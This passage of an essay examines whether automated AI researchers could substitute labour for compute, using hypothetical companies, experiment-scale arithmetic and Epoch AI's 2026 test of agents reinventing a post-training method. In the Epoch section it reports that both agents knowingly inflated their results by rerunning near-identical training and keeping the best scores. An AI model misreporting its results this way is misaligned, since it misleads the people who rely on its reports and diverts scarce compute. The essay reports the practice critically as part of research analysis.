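| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | the median at a leading laboratory | mixed | the world's best 100 |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Most readers would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp, even with the same compute. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that, if so, AutomatedCorp should achieve far more than NormalCorp. They guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp, and that AutomatedCorp would make progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

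Cutting an input a hundredfold may change output more than raising it a hundredfold. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water, for example, grows much less wheat, but one with a hundred times the usual water grows hardly any more. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this difference matters much, because the compute used in AI research grew by more than seven orders of magnitude after AlexNet, and neither labour nor compute clearly became the limit at any point.

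The main objection in the comments on *Slow corporations* is that total compute is the wrong measure. If researchers learn mainly from experiments close to the size of the largest models, they are limited by how many of those experiments they can run. That number did not grow by seven orders of magnitude, because the largest models grew too. One commenter, who admitted to having no inside knowledge, guessed that laboratories prove new algorithms in tests that use at least 1% of the final run's compute.

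At 40% of peak speed, each company's 10 million H100-years come to a little over 10^29 FLOP. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine AI researchers that took about 10^28 FLOP to train, so a test at 1% of that compute takes 10^26 FLOP. NormalCorp could run about 1,260 of these tests, or one for every three employees. AutomatedCorp spends a fifth of its compute on running its AI researchers, which leaves enough for about 1,000 tests, or one for every 200 researchers. Whether AutomatedCorp makes much faster progress depends on how well each group of 200 can use theory, small experiments and earlier results to choose its one large test.

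Defenders of small-scale work gave two replies. One is that researchers should be able to learn most of what they need from experiments that are well below the largest size but still large in absolute terms. Tom Davidson had told Josephson something similar. The successes of scaling ladders support this, but reinforcement learning is a counterexample. A commenter asked whether any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2 could have produced reasoning models. STaR, the forerunner of reasoning models, failed with GPT-2.

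The other reply is that AutomatedCorp could design its methods for runs of 10^25 FLOP, in which case it would have enough compute for about 10,000 full-size runs. By one commenter's estimate, giving up three orders of magnitude of compute would set the company back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which it might quickly recover. This would work for ideas that already show their value at 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 took only a third of that, so the company could have discovered reinforcement learning for reasoning. But it would miss ideas that need more compute, and it would have no way of knowing how many.

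The strongest form of the objection is that findings never carry over to models 100 times larger. One commenter noted that if this were true, nothing researchers have learned so far would help them build much more powerful systems. Yet they still use transformers and mixture-of-experts models, which they first tested at very small scale.

The data do not settle whether labour can replace compute in AI research. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied the question using figures from four leading laboratories. Their estimates suggested that it could when they counted total research compute, but not when they accounted for the growing size of the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions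 than most people realise.

The best evidence would come from a laboratory that gave its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute. Cunningham and colleagues admit this would be expensive, and suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The managers' answers would be informed guesses, but better than what outsiders have now.

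### Epoch AI's test of automated research

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported a direct test of whether AI can do this kind of research (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch asked two AI agents to invent a way of improving a model after pretraining. It compared their work with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and had to build a method that beat a strong baseline.

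GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. Epoch AI lowered the figure to 15% after correcting for the slowdown. The gain seems to have come from existing methods that the agent copied. Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement.

Both agents inflated their reported results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. The records show that they knew the repeats would have this effect, and Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The practice is particularly harmful when a laboratory uses small tests to ration compute. If chance typically shifts a score by one point, the best of ten runs of a worthless method will look about 1.5 points better than the method is. Under the level rule, that method could advance to a large test instead of a good idea whose results were reported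 honestly.

Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training also failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build it too, but gave up after several negative experiments. A researcher who rations compute risks the same mistake of dropping a working idea because its early results are poor. Claude's version may have had a fault, though, in which case more compute would not have helped.

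The test shows that these agents were poor at inventing and carrying out one research project with a fixed budget. It provides little evidence about whether they could choose well among expensive ideas. SDPO was already known to work at the scale of the test, so the agents never had to decide whether a disappointing idea deserved a run 100 times larger. The test also covered only one method, and better models have since replaced the ones it used.

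Other evidence on judgement is more favourable to AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. In another experiment they describe, however, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run, while human researchers kept finding more. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* compares this to picking the lowest fruit first, and cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's impression that agents hold back on open-ended ideas.

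If that pattern lasts, automated researchers will be most useful for small improvements that are cheap to check, and expensive ideas will remain neglected. But the pattern may not last long. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from their tests of public models that the relevant abilities are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds that most tests still cover narrow tasks with easily verified answers.

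OpenRSI, a project to test AI agents on the development of large models, is planning tasks that more closely resemble the decision a laboratory faces. Its sample pretraining task would allow about 18,400 H100-hours per run, six times as many GPU-hours as Epoch AI's agents had. The task uses a scaling ladder from 550 million to about 2.5 billion parameters.
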